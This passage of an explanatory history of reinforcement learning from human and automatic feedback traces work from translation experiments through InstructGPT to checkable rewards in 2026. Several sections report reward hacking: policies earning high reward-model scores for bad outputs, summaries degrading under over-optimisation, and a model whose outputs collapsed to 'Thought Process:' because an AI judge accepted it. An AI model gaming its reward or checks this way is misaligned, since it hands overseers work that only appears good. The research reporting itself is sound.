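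The author found and removed the rule, and collected about 7,400 ratings between November 2019 and January 2020. The tuned model seemed to repeat itself less, but in a blind test its tunes won only 93 of 210 comparisons with the untuned model's. The author suspected that 7,400 ratings were too few, since the summaries had needed up to 60,000. The author also found that the policy could easily get high scores from the reward model for bad tunes.

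## 2019 to 2026: What changed when the starting model was pretrained

In 2016, reinforcement learning added one point of BLEU to Google's English-French translation system, but human raters saw no improvement. In 2022, OpenAI used a similar kind of training on GPT-3, a language model pretrained on internet text. Labellers preferred the outputs of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model with 175 billion. One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing good outputs more frequent, so it achieves little with a model that rarely produces any. Researchers first tested this idea on translation systems.

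### A constant reward

REINFORCE can reward a word only after the model has drawn it. If a model keeps one adjustable score per word, as the station chatbot did for each reply, the average change in a word's score per draw is

α p (r − r̄),

where p is the word's probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward of the model's draws. Suppose that the right word earns 2 and every other word earns 1. If the right word has a probability of 30%, its score rises by 0.21 per draw. If its probability is 0.1%, its score rises by only 0.001.

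In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated this process with word probabilities from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the right word, 1 for each of the ten words that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. After 100,000 steps, the right word had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability had hardly risen even after a million steps, roughly the length of real training. The simulation also made learning easier than in real training, because the reward had no noise and the learning rate was about a thousand times the usual one.

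The real German-to-English translator already ranked the reference word first in about two-thirds of positions. In the remaining third, it ranked the reference word fourth or lower about half the time, so the simulation predicted that training would leave many errors uncorrected. With BLEU as the reward, REINFORCE raised the translator's score from 30.31 to 30.73. When the researchers instead gave every translation the same reward, the score rose to 30.72.

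Even a constant reward, which should teach a model nothing, can change its choices. The average change is zero, because r always equals r̄, but the individual steps are not zero. Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and every draw receives a reward of 1. In nine draws out of ten, the model draws the first word, and that word's score rises by 0.1. In the tenth, it draws another word, and the first word's score falls by 0.9, cancelling the gains. A translation model sees most contexts only a few times, so in many of them it never draws an unlikely word, and its first choice becomes more dominant. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. They suspected that it explained their gain in BLEU, since other researchers had improved text generators just by concentrating probability on the most likely words.

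They also proved that minimum risk training, the method of Shen and colleagues, doesn't maximise the expected reward and can converge to a different solution. They concluded that published gains from reinforcement learning in translation probably came either from such side effects or from promoting words the model already ranked near the top, which reranking could do more easily.

### Rewards matter when there is something to learn

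If this were true of translation in general, a translation model could learn almost nothing from its users. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the model in the earlier experiment had little left to learn, because the feedback was on sentences from the same data it had first been trained on. They compared two German-English models, one first trained on TED talks and the other on more general text, and gave both simulated ratings of translated talks. The table shows the models' BLEU scores on new talks.

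| Feedback on TED talks | Translator trained on talks | Translator new to talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU as reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus the average past reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Full references | – | 29.38 |

The translation model that was new to talks gained up to 6.7 points when trained with real rewards and nothing when trained with a constant reward. The constant reward also concentrated the model's probabilities more than any other method, so this concentration, called peakiness, can't explain the gains. When the researchers made the model sample more varied words, more of the right words moved up from the lowest ranks. Choshen and colleagues had thought such a rise nearly impossible.

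The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment, the translation model already trained on talks gained about half a point at most, close to the 0.42 points that Choshen and colleagues had found. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also accept that none of these methods would work with a randomly initialized model, because it would never sample a translation worth rewarding. Their experiment shows that a translation model can learn from informative rewards, but those rewards came from BLEU. The eBay trial had shown that real users' ratings may contain much less information.

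### Random rewards and mathematics

A similar dispute began in 2025 over mathematics. Developers were training language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a series of worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Before this training, the model had solved 49.4% of them.

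| What earned a reward | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about whether an answer is right. If a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, right answers earn 1 − *a* − *b* more reward on average than wrong ones. For a coin toss, both shares are 0.5, so the difference is zero. Something other than the reward must therefore have raised the score, and it depended on the model. The same uninformative rewards nearly always failed to help two other model families, Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse.

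Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often solved problems by writing Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of problems right with code and 28.0% without it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90%, even with random rewards. The increase in code use explains only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, and using it in every answer would have raised the score to 60.9%. With random rewards, the model reached 70.8%.

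The February 2026 revision of the paper describes how random rewards could favour what a model already does. The training algorithm limits how far each update can change a word's probability, in proportion to its current value. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. For a word with a probability of 90%, the cap would be 108%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit doesn't restrict its rise. The limit therefore holds back unlikely words more than likely ones, and random pushes up and down no longer cancel out.

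*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offered a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems published after its release. The paper also found that the standard chat format lowered the model's initial score, so part of the apparent gain came from adjusting to the format.

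They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and they took the model past what the researchers regarded as its original limit. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on a 2025 competition whose questions were too recent for any of the models to have seen. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

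Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, model how random rewards could help even without leaked test problems. They also cite other researchers' experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent gain and sometimes did harm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts when trained on the same outputs with the same random rewards. It argues that such training can only bring out what the starting model can already produce.

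### What pretraining supplies

These experiments support a limited version of the claim that pretraining supplies the good outputs and feedback selects them. A model's starting probabilities determine which outputs reinforcement learning can find in a practical number of samples. This is why MIXER had to begin with imitation, and it helps explain why 5,000 human choices were enough to make GPT-2's stories more cheerful.

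The content of the feedback can still matter. Rewards assigned by coin toss worked on a model that had probably memorised much of the test, but the translation model that was new to talks and the model solving new arithmetic problems needed real rewards. Feedback can also produce answers that a model almost never gave before, by reinforcing steps it already takes fairly often. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model picks the right option at each step half the time. It gets the whole solution right about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the chance at each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time.

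The small early gains are also hard to compare with the large later ones, because researchers mostly measured the early gains in BLEU and the later ones by how often people preferred the new output. A gain in BLEU can't be converted into a percentage of preferences. The later projects also had larger and more carefully collected sets of judgements. Pretraining probably explains much of the difference, but these comparisons can't isolate its effect.

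### Better labels for summaries

OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 summariser had learned to copy from its input. In the next project, Stiennon and colleagues changed both the model and the labelling. They returned to Reddit posts in 2020, using GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, which they first trained to imitate summaries written by Reddit users.

The researchers sent labellers large batches of paired summaries, retrained the models on everything collected so far, and repeated the process, rather than asking for judgements continuously while the policy trained. Working in batches removed the half-hour deadline that had made bad answers hard to catch. The researchers also wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave labellers regular feedback on their work. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, and researchers agreed with one another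 on 73%, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random.

Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, won 43% of such comparisons. The larger model trained on feedback did better than the smaller one, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but labellers preferred its summaries about 65% of the time even after an adjustment for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without further training, although all its feedback had concerned Reddit posts.

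Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their comparison with imitation. Collecting the judgements took thousands of hours, and they couldn't afford to have people spend as long writing high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that feedback worked better than imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing good ones.

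The researchers also tested what happens when training optimizes a policy too strongly for the reward model's score. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. At first, the summaries improved as the predicted reward rose, but eventually they got worse as it rose further. The KL penalty therefore guards against gibberish and also keeps the policy producing the kinds of summary for which the reward model's predictions are still useful.

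The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Still, the reward model predicted labellers' preferences better than ROUGE did. ROUGE matched their choices in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained by imitation, and in only about half, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on feedback.

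### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to requests from OpenAI's customers. Most were for writing, brainstorming or answers to questions, and only 4% were for summaries. The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained them in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
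2. For another 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. The model from the first step answered 31,000 further requests, and PPO, the algorithm used for GPT-2, made answers with a high predicted reward more likely. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the model from the first step.

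Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, but pairs from one ranking are closely related. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. It did better when they trained it on all the pairs from one request together.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. That figure overstates how much ability the training added, because GPT-3 already had some of that ability but did not show it by default. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow requests, so when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments, which is a plausible way for a web page to continue. InstructGPT wrote the story. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples, its answers improved without any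 further training, and the rate at which labellers preferred InstructGPT fell to 71%.

The same reasoning helps to explain how a model with 1.3 billion parameters could beat one with 175 billion. The smaller model had no more knowledge, but it had been trained to do what the customer asked. A better test of what reinforcement learning added to imitation is to compare the large InstructGPT model with the large model from the first step, which had only learned to copy the contractors' answers. Labellers preferred the InstructGPT model 73% of the time.

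The first and third steps for the largest model together took about 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. The training also carried over to kinds of requests that contractors had rarely or never judged. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of the training requests were in English. None of the early systems could generalize like this, because a translation system trained on feedback could still only translate.

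The third step made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French. Increasing the KL penalty did not fully fix this. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the reinforcement step worked better, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on a few tests, including translation.

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately, then listed possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it answered this way because they had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

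### What later training inherited

Much of this procedure resembles earlier work, but that doesn't show that the ideas came from it. The table separates links that the later papers document from those based only on similarity.

| Part of the later procedure | Earlier example | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| The overall procedure | GPT-2 trained on people's choices | Ouyang and colleagues say that they follow this work and that of Stiennon and colleagues |
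| Reward model trained on comparisons | Rankers for search results, including Joachims's | Stiennon and colleagues say that their approach was developed there |
| KL penalty | Jaques and colleagues' chatbots | Stiennon and colleagues cite them for it |
| People's feedback as a reward for text | Chatbots and translators of 2016 to 2019 | Ouyang and colleagues name these as an influence |
| A whole reply treated as one action | Translation experiments of 2017 | Ahmadian and colleagues cite them, in 2024 |
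| Ordinary language training mixed into the reinforcement step | Paulus and colleagues' summariser | Resemblance |
| Rankings or ratings turned into pairs | SPoT | Resemblance |
| A formula that predicts users' satisfaction | PARADISE | Resemblance |

The documented links to earlier work vary in strength. Stiennon and colleagues name a specific source for the KL penalty, whereas Ouyang and colleagues mention the early chatbots and translators in one sentence, without saying which ideas they took from that work. Researchers also carried ideas forward themselves. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiments with robots and games, also worked on InstructGPT.

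Neither paper's account of earlier research mentions PARADISE or SPoT. Researchers who want to predict opinions will probably think of fitting a formula to past opinions, so the two groups may well have reached similar solutions independently.

### The return of REINFORCE

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) made the most direct use of the translation work. PPO, which OpenAI had used since its experiments with GPT-2, treats each word as a separate action and estimates how well the reply is going after each one. It can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model and a critic that makes these estimates. The reward model scores only finished replies, so *Back to Basics* treated the whole reply as one action, as Kreutzer and Nguyen had done with simulated ratings of translations in 2017, and returned to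 REINFORCE. Kreutzer was also a co-author of the 2024 paper.

Earlier researchers had often found REINFORCE too unstable for text. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to weak starting models. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible words at each point, so its samples vary less and the updates are steadier. PPO limits the size of each update to prevent destructive ones, but this limit affected less than 5% of the training signal on average, and removing it made little difference.

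A basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate, depending on the model and the data. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares several replies to the same prompt, also outperformed PPO in every setting tested.

Choshen and colleagues had described the same concentration of probability as a weakness, because it keeps a model from trying unlikely words. Concentration makes learning steadier when good replies are among the likely ones, but prevents learning when they aren't. Better pretraining makes it more common for good replies to be among the likely ones.

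GRPO, the usual algorithm for training on checkable answers, also samples a group of replies and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, though it then divides by the spread of the rewards. Google's translator had subtracted the same kind of average in 2016. This is again only a resemblance, but the central calculation has changed little.

### From better text to alignment

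The purpose of the research changed more than its mathematics. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 22 early papers published between 2014 and 2019 and found that none aimed to align a system with human values. The early researchers wanted translations or conversations that people would prefer, and most assumed that people's preferences were stable and widely shared. In 50 later papers on large language models, some researchers tried to reduce offensive, unsafe or immoral text, while others still mainly tried to improve quality.

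This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of its own work. In 2017, within the period that Kirk and colleagues describe, Christiano and colleagues presented learning from comparisons as a contribution to AI safety. However, the survey left out research on games, so their experiments with robots and Atari were outside its scope. The survey also places OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and on summaries in the group concerned with quality, although Stiennon and colleagues say they were partly motivated by longer-term worries about misaligned AI. They note that a summariser's mistakes are fairly easy to spot and do little harm, but they expect those of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous.

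Researchers interested in safety can run an experiment that aims at better summaries. The early translation researchers and OpenAI used similar methods for different long-term reasons, and a reader could not infer those reasons from the results alone.

A more general model also made questions of value harder to avoid. A system that translates product titles seldom has to handle harmful requests, but a model that accepts any instruction does. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and found that these aims conflict. Labellers put helpfulness first during training, even if a request was potentially harmful, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The finished model usually followed instructions, and when asked to be offensive, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

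Ouyang and colleagues list the people whose preferences InstructGPT reflects, and don't claim to have aligned it with human values in general. The list includes about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers who supplied the requests. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and to limit costs, usually only one contractor judged each set of answers. Cobot had kept a separate policy for each user, but InstructGPT combined everyone's judgements in one reward model. Its developers suggested that later models might adapt to different groups.

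### Human judgements in 2026

In 2026, people's comparisons are one of several sources of reward. An April 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun still presents the three steps of InstructGPT as the standard way to align a language model, and treats AI feedback and checkable rewards as extensions. In AI feedback, another model compares or scores the answers, but people may still decide what it should look for. For example, in one method that Kirk and colleagues describe, people write principles and a model applies them.

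Human judgements now play a much smaller role in training models for mathematics and programming. Gupta and Joshi report that most open models built for reasoning now rely on checkable rewards. A program compares an answer with a key or runs the model's code on tests, which is inexpensive and needs no one to judge individual answers. Developers are extending the approach to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a language model often checks answers against a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi give no figure for the share of training that still depends on people's judgements. People's preferences remain most useful where no answer key exists, as with the poem about the goldfish, though AI judges now do some of the judging there too.

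Automatic checks reintroduce several problems from the early research. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", much as BLEU penalised good paraphrases. In one audit, four versions of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key. These errors depend on how an answer is written, whereas random errors mostly just slow learning, much like the variable raters in Nguyen and colleagues' simulations. In one experiment, a model's score on MATH-500 rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with a rise to 76% when all the rewards were correct.

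Errors that a model can learn to exploit do far more damage. Some AI judges accept a single colon as an answer. In one training run, 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it as a solution. A fixed checker can also become less reliable as the model it checks improves. One checker that worked without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Christiano and colleagues had encountered a similar problem in Pong, which they solved by asking people for new comparisons throughout training.
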